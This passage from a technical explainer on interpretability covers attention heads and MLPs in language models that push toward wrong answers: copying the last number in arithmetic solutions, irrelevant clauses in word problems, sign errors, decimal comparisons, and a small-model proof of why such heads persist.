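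Where the planted name agreed with the review, disabling the heads lowered accuracy by 8.3 and 13.9 points. The names always agreed with the label in the training set, so the heads were useful there. They became competing heads when the names in the test no longer reliably matched the label.

Shortcuts that nobody planted may be harder to trace. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted the names in fewer reviews, more components took part in the shortcut. At the lowest frequencies, even the most important head responded almost identically to planted and random names.

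### Three tests of function

| Test | Copy suppression (head 10.7) | Planted shortcut (Label Heads) |
|---|---|---|
| What does the head attend to? | an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict | the actor's name |
| What does it write? | a lower score for that token | a higher score for the label linked to the name |
| What does removal do to the loss on ordinary text? | raises it by 0.0102 | unknown; the researchers measured accuracy on reviews only |

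A single attention pattern can fit either copy suppression or a shortcut, so the attention test requires changing the prompt or the signal that reaches the head. A copy suppression head should stop attending to a word when earlier layers no longer predict it, while a shortcut head should keep responding to its cue as long as the cue is present.

Head 10.7 attends to the correct name, which also distinguishes it from the heads that help on a name task by lowering the repeated name's score. *Copying Before Suppression* found that the strongest of those heads in the fully trained Pythia-160M gave 93% of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name.

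Researchers can estimate what a head writes from its weights, but they need to check the estimate on real text. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) tested such estimates for several functions in GPT-2 XL. Its weight-based scores for copying had a correlation of 0.95 with the heads' outputs for words without context, but only 0.65 for words in context.

Two heads can also have similar outputs but different functions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found heads in small models that lower the scores of numbers they attend to. These heads seem to make small adjustments to the copying head's output. They can't be responding to its prediction the way head 10.7 does, because they cannot read that output. A negative score also doesn't show that a head is harmful. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) studied models that process images and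 text. Removing the heads with the most negative scores on two spatial tasks gradually lowered performance instead of consistently improving it.

If removing a head raises the loss on ordinary text, the loss test shows that the head is useful outside the chosen task, but it could still be a shortcut head. Relying on a cue that usually goes with the right answer also lowers that loss, as the association between "amphibian" and "frog" probably does, so the experimenter needs the other two tests to tell the explanations apart. If removal lowers the loss on a broad sample of text, copy suppression of the kind found in head 10.7 is an unlikely explanation.

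## Arithmetic: copying the last number instead of calculating

Researchers planted the actors' names in the movie reviews as a cue. Worked arithmetic solutions contain a similar cue naturally, because they usually end with the answer. A model that has just read or written such a solution can copy the last number instead of calculating the answer.

In May 2026, researchers measured how much three small instruction-tuned models copy the last number instead of calculating the answer on GSM8K word problems. The models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, solved 67.2%, 44.8% and 66.2% of 500 problems, respectively, when they wrote their own steps. The study isolates the readout, the stage after the steps when the model states its answer.

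### Editing the worked solution

The researchers gave each model a problem and a human-written solution, followed by the four hash signs that introduce the final answer in GSM8K, so the model only had to supply that answer. The main tests used problems that the model got right with the unedited solution, roughly 210 to 335 per model, so Qwen and Llama start from almost 100% accuracy.

The researchers then edited the solution and put it back. In an invented example, the problem is to find how many cakes a bakery sells in total if it sells 20 on Monday and three times as many on Tuesday. The edits don't change the question, so the right answer is always 80.

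| Version | Worked solution (invented) | Last number |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | On Tuesday it sells 20 × 3 = 60. In total it sells 20 + 60 = 80. | 80 |
| All numbers corrupted | On Tuesday it sells 26 × 2 = 42. In total it sells 26 + 42 = 104. | 104 |
| Right answer kept | On Tuesday it sells 26 × 2 = 42. In total it sells 26 + 42 = 80. | 80 |
| Wrong last number | On Tuesday it sells 20 × 3 = 60. In total it sells 20 + 60 = 104. | 104 |
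| Last number removed | On Tuesday it sells 20 × 3 = 60. | 60 |

Corrupting a number means raising or lowering it by about 30%, or by 1 if it is very small. With every number corrupted, Qwen was right about 8% of the time and Llama about 12%. Restoring only the right answer raised accuracy by 92.1 points in Qwen, 87.5 in Llama and about 54 in Gemma. Correcting the earlier steps as well added nothing in Qwen and 0.4 points in Llama. These two models gave the right answer even after a nonsensical solution, as long as it contained the right number.

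This shows that the models depend on the number, but they may have no alternative. A model of this size might be unable to add 20 and 60 without writing the sum down first.

### A wrong number does more harm than no number

The last two rows of the table show tests of that possibility. For the wrong-number version, the researchers left the earlier steps correct and replaced every occurrence of the right answer with one wrong number. For the other version, they cut the solution just before the sentence where the right answer first appears, which left about 79% of the text. The figures are accuracies in percent.

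| What the model reads before answering | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, wrong last number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Last number removed | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No worked solution | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The wrong-number version contains everything in the shortened one. In the bakery example, it sets out the sum, 20 + 60. But Qwen was right about five times as often without the extra sentence. So on roughly a third of the problems, Qwen could work out the answer from the remaining steps but gave a wrong answer when there was a number to copy.

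In about three-quarters of the shortened solutions, a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer, as 20 + 60 does here. Qwen solved 45.1% of these and 22.5% of the rest, while Llama solved 22.8% and 4.0%. Both models did better than with no worked solution, though Llama gained only two percentage points on the harder group.

The evidence from Gemma is limited. Its 5.8% is about 17 correct answers out of 292, compared with about three out of 312 when the last number was wrong. The abrupt ending may also have lowered its score, because Gemma scored about 15 points higher when the researchers ended the shortened solution with "The answer is determined by the steps above." Adding that sentence made little difference to Qwen's and Llama's scores.

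Copying could produce the wrong answer in two ways. It might take precedence, with the calculation still supporting 80 but the copied number getting a higher score. Or it might suppress the calculation, either by lowering the score of 80 or by stopping the model from working it out. The researchers don't determine which happens, and accuracy can't distinguish the two because 104 ranks first either way. A better test would compare the score of 80 with and without the wrong number. If that score stays the same and only the score of 104 rises, precedence is enough to explain the result.

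Copying is also a reasonable way to predict text, since the next number after a solution that ends "= 104" is almost certain to be 104. It counts as a shortcut here because the intended computation answers the bakery question, and the text leading up to the answer no longer answers it.

### Which numbers the models copy

In another test, the researchers left the correct solution intact and added a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 83." Qwen and Llama copied the added number 87% to 95% of the time, whether it was one away from the right answer or a random number of similar size. Gemma often failed to give a usable answer in this format even without the extra sentence. On the 196 problems where it gave one, it copied the added number 12% to 19% of the time.

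Gemma can therefore reject a wrong number when the right one is still in the text, but its results of 1.0% and 5.8% show that it depends on finding the right one there.

The wording around the number strongly affects how often models copy it. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which each model copied the wrong number.

| Added text | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is 83." | 89.3 | 87.7 |
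| "But wait, actually it should be 83." | 77.0 | 84.6 |
| "83" alone | 44.8 | 26.0 |
| "Note: 83" | 20.6 | 33.9 |

So the models copy the last number when the text presents it as an answer, not just because it comes last. Copying doesn't depend on the familiar hash signs, since it stayed above 90% in both models with three invented markers that were unlikely to have appeared in their training data. When the added number was an intermediate result, Llama copied it 25% of the time and Qwen 86%.

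Accuracy also depended on where the answer appeared. The researchers shuffled the other steps and placed the step containing the answer at five different points. Qwen was right 61.4% of the time when that step came first, 68.5% when it came three-quarters of the way through, and 99.2% when it came last. Llama's accuracy at the same positions was 66.7%, 76.7% and 96.3%. The jump at the end is consistent with a preference for the last number. But both models can evidently also find the answer elsewhere in the solution, though less reliably, since a model that could only copy the last number would have failed almost every time the answer came first.

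The researchers also looked at solutions the models wrote themselves. The final answer matched the last number in the steps 96% to 97% of the time. Among wrong answers, the match rate was still 94.5% for Qwen, 95.7% for Llama and 90.5% for Gemma. Accuracy was above 99% when the last number was the right answer and 3% or less when it wasn't.

The researchers take the matching errors as a sign of copying. These errors are weaker evidence than the edited solutions, because the same match would occur if a model miscalculated, wrote the wrong result as its last step and then gave it as the answer. The errors do show that the models rarely correct themselves between the last step and the answer.

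### The heads that carry the number

To find the heads involved, the researchers measured how strongly each head attended from the end of the text to the right answer. They ranked the heads on one set of problems and removed the highest-ranked ones on another. The solutions were unedited, so copying the last number gave the right answer.

| Model | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | top 5 heads: 99.0% to 79.0% | largest drop: 6.5 points |
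| Gemma-2-2B | top 5 heads: 69.7% to 64.8%; head 14.4 alone: down 19.4 points | 20 heads: down 52 points; head 14.4 alone: down 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | top 5 heads: no drop; top 20: 99.5% to 22.0% | 20 heads: down 33.5 points |

Llama's copying looks the most concentrated under zero ablation. The five heads (10.13, 11.14, 11.20, 12.13 and 15.12) lie within six layers, and the strongest, 11.14, gives 38% of its attention to the right answer. Removing random sets of five heads, matched by layer, caused no drop on average.

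In Qwen, the copying seems to be spread over many heads. Accuracy was still 85.5% with 14 of the 336 heads removed, then fell to 67.5% with the fifteenth and to 22.0% with the twentieth. The random comparison for Qwen removed only one set of five heads, so it doesn't show how much removing 20 random heads would lower accuracy.

Activation patching gives better evidence for Qwen because it doesn't put the model into an artificial state. Shuffling the steps lowered accuracy to 69.3%. Copying the outputs of 20 heads from the ordered run into the shuffled run raised it to 88.0% on problems not used to choose the heads. Only six of those heads were among the 20 that attended most to the right answer, so ranking heads by attention misses many of the ones that matter.

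It also missed Gemma's head 14.4, which is not among that model's top five. The two forms of ablation differ most for this head. Zeroing it caused a 19.4-point drop, but replacing its output with its average caused a drop of only 0.5. The average doesn't contain information about which number to copy, so losing that information doesn't explain the larger drop. Gemma's heads do seem to carry the number as a group, since mean ablation of 20 of them caused a 52-point drop.

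In Llama, by contrast, most of the effect disappears under mean ablation, so the claim that five heads are responsible for its copying depends mainly on zero ablation and is subject to that method's weaknesses.

In Llama and Gemma, the heads involved in copying overlap with induction heads more than chance would predict. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time, so copying an answer may partly reuse this general ability. In Qwen, the overlap is close to chance.

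After the researchers zeroed Llama's five heads, it got 21 of 100 problems wrong. None of the wrong answers was a straight copy, and 14 were two or three times the right answer, such as 160 or 240 for the bakery problem. The researchers describe this as a shift from copying errors to recalculation errors. However, the last number was the right answer, so a copy of it would have counted as correct and could not have appeared among the errors. The multiples also suggest that the right number still reached the output by some route and that the model then did something unnecessary with it.

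All these removals lowered accuracy, because the models also produce right answers by copying. These heads are useful on ordinary problems, unlike the ones whose removal improved SmolLM3's arithmetic. They would count as competing heads only on problems where the last number is wrong. Removing Llama's five heads on the wrong-number solutions would test this. If they hold the calculation back, accuracy should rise from 8.4% towards the 18.3% that Llama reached with no number to copy.

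### Larger models are choosier

The researchers repeated the main tests on two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two rows are in percentage points, and the last is the percentage of cases.

| Measure | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from putting back the right answer | 92.1 | 94.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| Further gain from correcting the steps | 0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
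| Copies an added wrong number | 88–95 | 9.5 | 87–95 | 4.5–31.7 |

The larger models still rely on the right answer being in the text, but they rarely output a wrong one that contradicts it. The steps also affect their answers more, especially Llama's. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because they tested only one larger model from each family.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) kept the reasoning steps correct and changed only the closing line, "The answer is …". Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer from that line in 59% of cases in one version of the test and in 100% in another with a stronger ending, compared with 9.5% in the readout study. The readout study added a wrong sentence to a complete solution instead of replacing the line that stated the answer. The rate also varies widely between the two versions of Garcia's test, so a model's size alone doesn't determine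 whether it copies.

The 100% figure ignores minus signs, which the model often put in front of its answers for no apparent reason. If only exact matches count, the model followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, but its accuracy was zero under either rule.

Size still makes a large difference when the test stays the same. On the version where Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did so 6% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 1%. Each figure comes from 100 problems. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, followed the wrong line 30% of the time.

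Garcia also removed the closing line. With minus signs again ignored, Qwen2.5-7B was then right 99% of the time, compared with zero when the line was wrong. This resembles the contrast in the smaller models, but it is weaker evidence of calculation, because removing only a sentence of the form "The answer is …" may leave the result in the step before it, where the model could read it. The readout study instead cut everything from the first appearance of the answer onwards.

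Instruction tuning doesn't seem to cause the copying. Garcia found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line 90% of the time. In the readout study, putting back the right answer gained 73 points in the base version of the small Qwen model and 33.5 points in the base version of Gemma. Both gains were smaller than in the tuned versions, so tuning may strengthen copying. Even after training on reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 copied an added wrong number in 70.6% of cases.

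### Tasks without a number to copy

If the small models tolerate shuffled steps because they copy the final number, shuffling should lower accuracy more when the answer isn't a number. The readout study tested this on two sets of puzzles with three lettered options, where random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Task | Model | Ordered steps | Shuffled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Qwen | 89.5% | 39.5% |
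| Logical deduction | Llama | 43.1% | 9.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Qwen | 88.7% | 58.5% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Llama | 71.9% | 35.9% |

Three of the four results were near or below chance. On GSM8K, shuffled steps still gave Qwen 68% of the benefit of ordered steps, and Llama 83%. The prediction held, but the puzzles differ from word problems in other ways. Following a series of swaps requires knowing their order, whether or not the solver tends to copy. The result shows where the copying account stops applying, but it doesn't prove that copying explains the difference.

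### Reading an answer and working one out

The readout study tested only how a model states an answer after reading the finished steps, so it doesn't show that the steps were useless while the model was writing them. Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B as it wrote its own solutions and asked for the answer immediately. The model was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after it, 14% after the second and 27% after the third, compared with 56% when it finished. The model developed the answer as it wrote, and copying the last number at the end then passes on the result, including any mistake.

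A wrong number can also affect the answer much less if the model is free to keep writing. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step of a correct solution by Gemma-2-9B, deleted everything after it so that the corrupted step came last, and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the continuation reached a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. On a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems, changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases.

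Gemma-2-9B is several times larger than the models in the readout study, so the low figure for GSM8K may reflect its size as well as its being allowed to continue writing. To separate these effects, one could give the 1-to-2-billion-parameter models the same corrupted steps and let them continue too.

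## Arithmetic: irrelevant clauses, wrong signs and decimal comparisons

In the copying tests, the misleading number came at the end of a worked solution, but it can also be part of the question. Suppose we add "five of Tuesday's cakes are smaller than usual" to the bakery problem (20 cakes on Monday, three times as many on Tuesday). The total is still 80, but a model that subtracts the five will answer 75.

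In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) added an irrelevant clause to each of 5,000 word problems. When the clause seemed to require a calculation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's accuracy with written-out steps fell from 95.0% to 78.0%. It fell only to 89.8% when the clause used the same number in a neutral way, as in "the shop has five windows", and to 94.1% when the clause was neutral and had no digits. Most of the drop therefore came from the apparent need for a calculation, not from the extra length or the extra number.

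### Four stages in a word problem

Qu and Gomes argue that the model solves a word problem in four stages, each ending at a particular layer. The table shows these stages for the bakery problem.

| Stage | Last layer (of 80) | In the bakery problem | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | an amount, a multiple of it, and a total | a classifier can no longer detect names from the story (78% accuracy falls to 53%, near chance) |
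| Operation planning | 36 | a + a × k | activation patching |
| Operand binding | 40 | a = 20, k = 3 | a classifier can detect the numbers (77%) |
| Computation | 80 | 80 | a classifier can detect the answer (93%) |

The classifiers read the vector just before the final answer. They can't detect a plan directly, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms, so the researchers used patching to locate the second stage. They took pairs of questions of the same length, one of which needed an extra operation, and replaced the vectors at every position of that question with those from the other. Up to layer 22, this affected the answer as much as replacing the whole question would. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 21%, which suggests that later positions had already read which operations they needed.

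When two problems needed the same operations but had different numbers, the effect was still 62% at layer 39 and fell to 26% at layer 40. The model therefore seems to read the operations from the question before it reads the numbers.

The researchers then took 346 pairs of questions in which the model answered correctly with a neutral clause but wrongly with an irrelevant one. Patching in activations from the question with the neutral clause fully restored the right answer's score up to layer 22, but the effect fell to 10% by layer 36. The irrelevant clause therefore affects the answer in the layers where the model seems to choose its operations.

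### Heads that write for or against the irrelevant clause

To find the heads involved, Qu and Gomes looked at 720 failures where the model's written steps used the number from the irrelevant clause. They located the first sentence that used it and measured how each head affected the score of that sentence's first token, t:

score = Σₚ a(p) · u(t)·w(p)

The sum runs over the tokens p of the irrelevant clause, where a(p) is the head's attention to p and w(p) is what the head would write if it attended only to p. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads promoted the sentence (scores above 0.0001) and 134 suppressed it (scores below −0.0001).

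This is a loose way to choose heads. It selects more than a quarter of all the heads in those layers. Also, a sentence may open with an ordinary word such as "The", and a head that raises the score of that word isn't necessarily promoting the wrong operation.

The researchers then zeroed the heads on 4,752 problems that the model had solved without an irrelevant clause. They also doubled the heads' outputs on problems that the model had got wrong with an irrelevant clause.

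| Heads | Number | Solved problems still right after zeroing | Failed problems right after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | 134 | 47% | 51% |
| Promoting | 163 | 6% | 33% |
| Both groups | 297 | 2% | 45% |
| Random, from other layers | 135 | 98% | 19% |

Doubling the suppressing heads repaired about half of the failures. Doubling random heads repaired 19%, so about 32 percentage points of the effect are specific to the suppressing heads.

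The promoting heads don't behave like competing heads. Although their direct contributions favour the wrong sentence, doubling these heads also repaired failures, and zeroing them made the model fail 94% of the problems it had solved. Qu and Gomes don't report the direct test, which is zeroing them on the failed problems, but this seems unlikely to help because the model needs these heads for ordinary problems. The error seems to arise because heads that normally help plan the calculation also take in the irrelevant clause.

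The model's mistakes without these heads support this account. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads had been zeroed, read 60 failures for each set of heads. They classed 91% of the failures as planning errors when the chosen heads were zeroed, compared with 10% when random heads were. In one problem, the model had to work out how long fog takes to cover a city 42 miles across if it covers 3 miles every 398 minutes. With random heads zeroed, the model planned correctly but made an arithmetic error, answering 5,570 instead of 5,572. With the chosen heads zeroed, it answered 398, which is the time for only 3 miles.

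The evidence that doubling these heads repairs answers is weaker than the evidence that the model needs them. The random heads used for comparison came from other layers, so doubling any heads in layers 23 to 36 might help. Qu and Gomes also don't describe testing the repair on a separate set of failures, but they chose the heads by what the heads write rather than by how many answers they repair, which limits the effect of luck.

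They also doubled the heads only on failed problems, where accuracy could not fall. The model failed about 22% of the problems with irrelevant clauses, so fixing 51% of those would raise its overall accuracy by about 11 points. That gain would be canceled if doubling the heads also broke 14% of the answers the model already got right.

The repair was also much smaller in other models. In Gemma-2-9B, doubling the suppressing heads repaired 31% of failures, doubling the promoting heads repaired 37%, and doubling random heads repaired 22%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 26% for suppressing heads, 24% for promoting heads and 21% for random heads, so the chosen heads did little better than random ones.

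### One wrong sign

A model can also choose the right operations and still write a plus where it needs a minus. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied such errors in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. One task was to calculate determinants, which are numbers computed from a square grid of numbers by alternately adding and subtracting terms. The other was integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a minus sign with each use.

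When setting out the terms of one determinant, Qwen2.5-72B got every magnitude right but one sign wrong. This changed the sum from 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83 to 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323.

The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the wrong sign and used the logit lens to measure the written sign's lead at each layer, which is its logit minus that of the other sign. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. It also peaked late for most correct signs, so the timing isn't specific to errors.

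On determinant errors, neither sign was clearly ahead halfway through the network in four of the five models, where the median lead was within 2 logits of zero. In the fifth, Phi-4, the wrong sign already led by a median of 4.2 logits. So, unlike in the negation study, the lens doesn't show the right answer forming first and later layers overriding it.

### MLPs that push towards minus

Direct logit attribution pointed mainly to MLPs in the last layers. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A "stamp" pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes, while an "amplifier" strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. The MLP in layer 75 of Qwen is a stamp. Even when the model correctly wrote a plus in a determinant, this MLP reduced the plus sign's lead by 1.02 on average. The MLP in layer 77 counteracted it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the MLP in layer 79 is an amplifier.

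The stamp pushes towards a minus sign, so it works against the right answer whenever the right sign is plus. However, in 104 of its 206 determinant errors, Qwen wrote a plus instead of a minus. The stamp pushed towards the right sign in those cases but was too weak, so it can't explain those errors.

The stamp may come from the way people write numbers. Texts mark negative results with a minus sign, as in "−67", but rarely put a plus sign before positive ones. The researchers haven't measured how often the two signs appear in training text. Across all five models, minus signs made up 1,037 of the 1,528 sign errors. Qwen's base version already had a stamp in layer 78, which shows that instruction tuning didn't create it.

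### Removing heads and MLPs

Agarwal and colleagues next removed components at the position just before the wrong sign. They tested 5 to 12 candidate heads in each model, one at a time, and no removal reversed a wrong sign in any case they tabulate. On held-out errors, the largest fall in the lead was 0.45. In Qwen, they also zeroed all the attention heads in layer 77 at once, which corrected none of 147 held-out determinant errors.

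Attention heads did have some influence on sign errors in Gemma-3-27B. Removing one head lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.01 on the integration errors used to choose components. On held-out errors, removing all the heads thought to promote the wrong sign reversed its lead in 5 of 73 cases.

Direct logit attribution would have been misleading in Phi-4. Head 36.33 added an average of 2.89 to the wrong sign's lead, more than any MLP in that model. But removing the head lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

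For the MLPs, the researchers removed only the part of the output along the "sign direction", which is the difference between the output directions for minus and plus, adjusted for the final normalisation. The table gives the results for held-out determinant errors.

| Model | Errors | Change in lead, best single MLP | Change in lead, chosen MLPs together | Wrong signs reversed | Reversed by random sets |
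|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 126 | −0.52 | −1.24 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 192 | −1.79 | −4.25 | 41 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 142 | −0.15 | −0.32 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Phi-4 | 150 | −0.21 | −0.19 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 147 | −0.46 | −2.52 | 24 | 2.1 |

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, several late MLPs together clearly support the wrong sign, although no single one accounts for it. Removing these MLPs left most of the wrong signs in place. In Phi, the chosen MLPs had no more effect than random ones.

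So a component that works against the right answer doesn't have to be an attention head, and a search that removes only heads could miss it. But these tests don't rule out heads as the original source of the error. A component that amplifies a preference must get that preference from somewhere else, and the researchers removed only a few late heads at one position. Earlier heads could have supplied the wrong information to the MLPs.

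### Steering the sign

The researchers then tried to change the sign by pushing the model away from minus. At two late layers, they replaced the output h with

h − α(h·d)d

where d is the sign direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength. At α = 1, this removes the part of the output along d. At α = 3, it reverses that part and doubles its size. The table shows what happened at α = 3 when the model had written a minus.

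| Model | Determinant errors flipped | Correct minus signs broken, determinants | Integration errors flipped | Correct minus signs broken, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 33 of 61 | 64 of 175 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 21 of 26 | 24 of 24 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 69 of 91 | 86 of 114 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 4 of 108 | 0 of 130 |
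| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 13 of 35 | 0 of 50 |

On the held-out integration problems, steering flipped 13 of Llama's 14 wrong minus signs. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs across the whole experiment, so the effect depends on the direction. But the direction distinguishes minus from plus regardless of whether the sign is correct. In Llama, steering flipped 95% of the correct minus signs in determinants and none of the 72 correct plus signs. Nine of the 42 flips on Llama's determinant errors reversed a sign that was already correct, which can happen because the replayed sign isn't always the one that made the solution wrong.

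The researchers scored only whether the sign flipped, not whether the solution was corrected, because at high strengths the models often failed to finish with a readable answer.

Phi barely responded to steering, even though its errors peaked late at least as consistently as the other models' did. The wrong sign's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, and about 15 layers contributed to it. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this failure before they scored the held-out cases. They also suggest that stamps respond to steering and amplifiers resist it, but their results don't fit that rule well. Llama's amplifier responded on 81% of the integration errors, compared with 37% for Qwen's stamps.

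### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce used its tool Monitor to look for the neurons responsible. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Transluce found clusters of neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and that weakening them reduced the error rate by 21%. These associations could cause the error because September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

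Sandoval proposes an explanation based on attention heads. The model gave the wrong answer when the prompt labelled the question "Q:" and ended with "A:", but the right answer when the question was followed by "Answer:". Copying layer 10's attention from the successful prompt into the failing one corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying it the other way caused the error.

Layer 10 has 32 heads, numbered from 0 to 31. Sandoval's more surprising claim is that copying any eight even-numbered heads repaired the error every time, while copying seven or fewer, or any set of odd-numbered heads, always failed. He concludes that the even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers.

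The evidence is much weaker than the number of trials suggests. Sandoval ran the model with a fixed random seed and at temperature 0, where it always chooses the highest-scoring token. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times under these conditions is equivalent to testing it once. The reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore does not show how well the repair would work on other questions.

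Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers.

| Pair | With "Q:" and "A:" | After copying layer 10's attention |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | still wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | not needed |

Only two pairs showed the error, and the intervention repaired one of them. The paper nevertheless describes the repair as working on 80% of the pairs.

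The paper also contradicts itself about how many heads are needed. Its introduction states that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no smaller set works even partially. Later sections report that eight are enough, and one figure shows single even-numbered heads succeeding every time. An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, although it fails everywhere else in the paper. Another appendix reports error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs, which can only give multiples of 10%.

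The reported running time doesn't fit the search either. There are 131,070 possible sets of only even heads or only odd heads, so testing each one 50 times would take about 6.6 million runs. The paper reports a total computing time of four to five hours, running one prompt at a time. That would require more than 360 runs per second, which isn't plausible for a model of this size on the single A100 GPU the paper lists.

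There is also no obvious reason why even and odd heads should differ. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so a head's number is only its place in a list. If 16 of the 32 heads, chosen at random, specialised in comparing numbers, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones is about 1 in 600 million. A bug in the code that selects or combines heads is a more likely cause of the pattern.

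Testing the claim properly would require many pairs of numbers that produce the error, sets of eight that mix even- and odd-numbered heads, and a check that the code changes only the chosen heads. The paper shows at most that changing layer 10's attention can reverse the model's answer to one question.

### When the same neurons fail in one format

A model's ability to do ordinary arithmetic can also depend on the format of the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three base Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and short word problems. Llama-3-8B answered 75.4% of multiplication problems correctly in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words. This may be because the model uses different neurons for each format, or because the same neurons respond differently.

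Naganna and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that mattered most in each format. Earlier work had found that such neurons follow simple rules of thumb. For 47 + 36, for example, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers between 80 and 100 while another raises the scores of numbers ending in 3, so both raise the score of 83. Naganna and colleagues found a group of important neurons common to all three formats. Removing these neurons damaged performance in each format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

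They then took calculations that Llama-3-8B got right as code or words but wrong as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from a shared set of neurons in the wrong state, not from separate circuits. However, copying activations from the successful run may have inserted the answer itself, because both runs used the same two numbers and so had the same right answer. The copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a classifier could usually read the answer from the successful run.

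Copying activations from a calculation with different numbers can distinguish these possibilities. If activations from 20 + 30 make the model answer "50" to 47 + 36, they carry the answer. If the model answers "83", they have helped it calculate. Even then, the original fault could lie earlier, such as in attention heads that pass the wrong numbers to these neurons.

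## Why training produces competing heads: evidence from small models

Removing a head from a trained model can show that the head is harmful, but not why it remains after training. To study how such heads arise, researchers use models that are simple enough to prove results about or small enough to train many times.

Nguyen and colleagues, who found removable heads in models of about three billion parameters, also proved that a competing head can remain even when training succeeds completely. Their proof uses a model with three attention heads and two tasks that conflict on one input.

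### Two tasks that disagree

Let U, V and W be independent random numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let a, b and c be fixed positive numbers. The model receives three numbers and predicts one:

- Task A: the input is (U, V, 0) and the right answer is bV.
- Task B: the input is (U, 0, W) and the right answer is aU + cW.

The model should ignore U in task A but use it in task B. Training gives the two tasks equal weight.

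The heads use ordinary softmax attention, but in this setting the prediction works out to a weighted sum of the inputs, w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each weight is the total of the three heads' contributions. U therefore gets the same weight, w₀, in both tasks. The average squared errors, or risks, are

R_A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

R_B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

The average risk is lowest when w₁ = b, w₂ = c and w₀ = a/2, halfway between the values of w₀ that the two tasks need. The table shows the result for a = 2 when one head supplies all of w₀ and nothing else.

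| Model | Weight on U | Risk on task A | Risk on task B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The intact model's weights minimize its average risk, yet removing one head makes it perfect at task A and worse at task B.

Different combinations of head contributions can produce the same best weights, but how much each head contributes affects what happens when it is removed. Suppose b = 3 and the three heads contribute equally to every weight. Removing one head would then cut the weight on U from 1 to 2/3, but also cut the weight on V from 3 to 2. The risk on task A would rise from 1 to 1.44.

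Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights avoids this even split and puts almost all of each input's weight in a single head. A head's contribution to that weight is roughly the product of four parameters that all start near zero. Each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, so growth starts very slowly and then accelerates. The head with the best starting values supplies the whole weight before the others have grown much, which leaves no error for them to correct.

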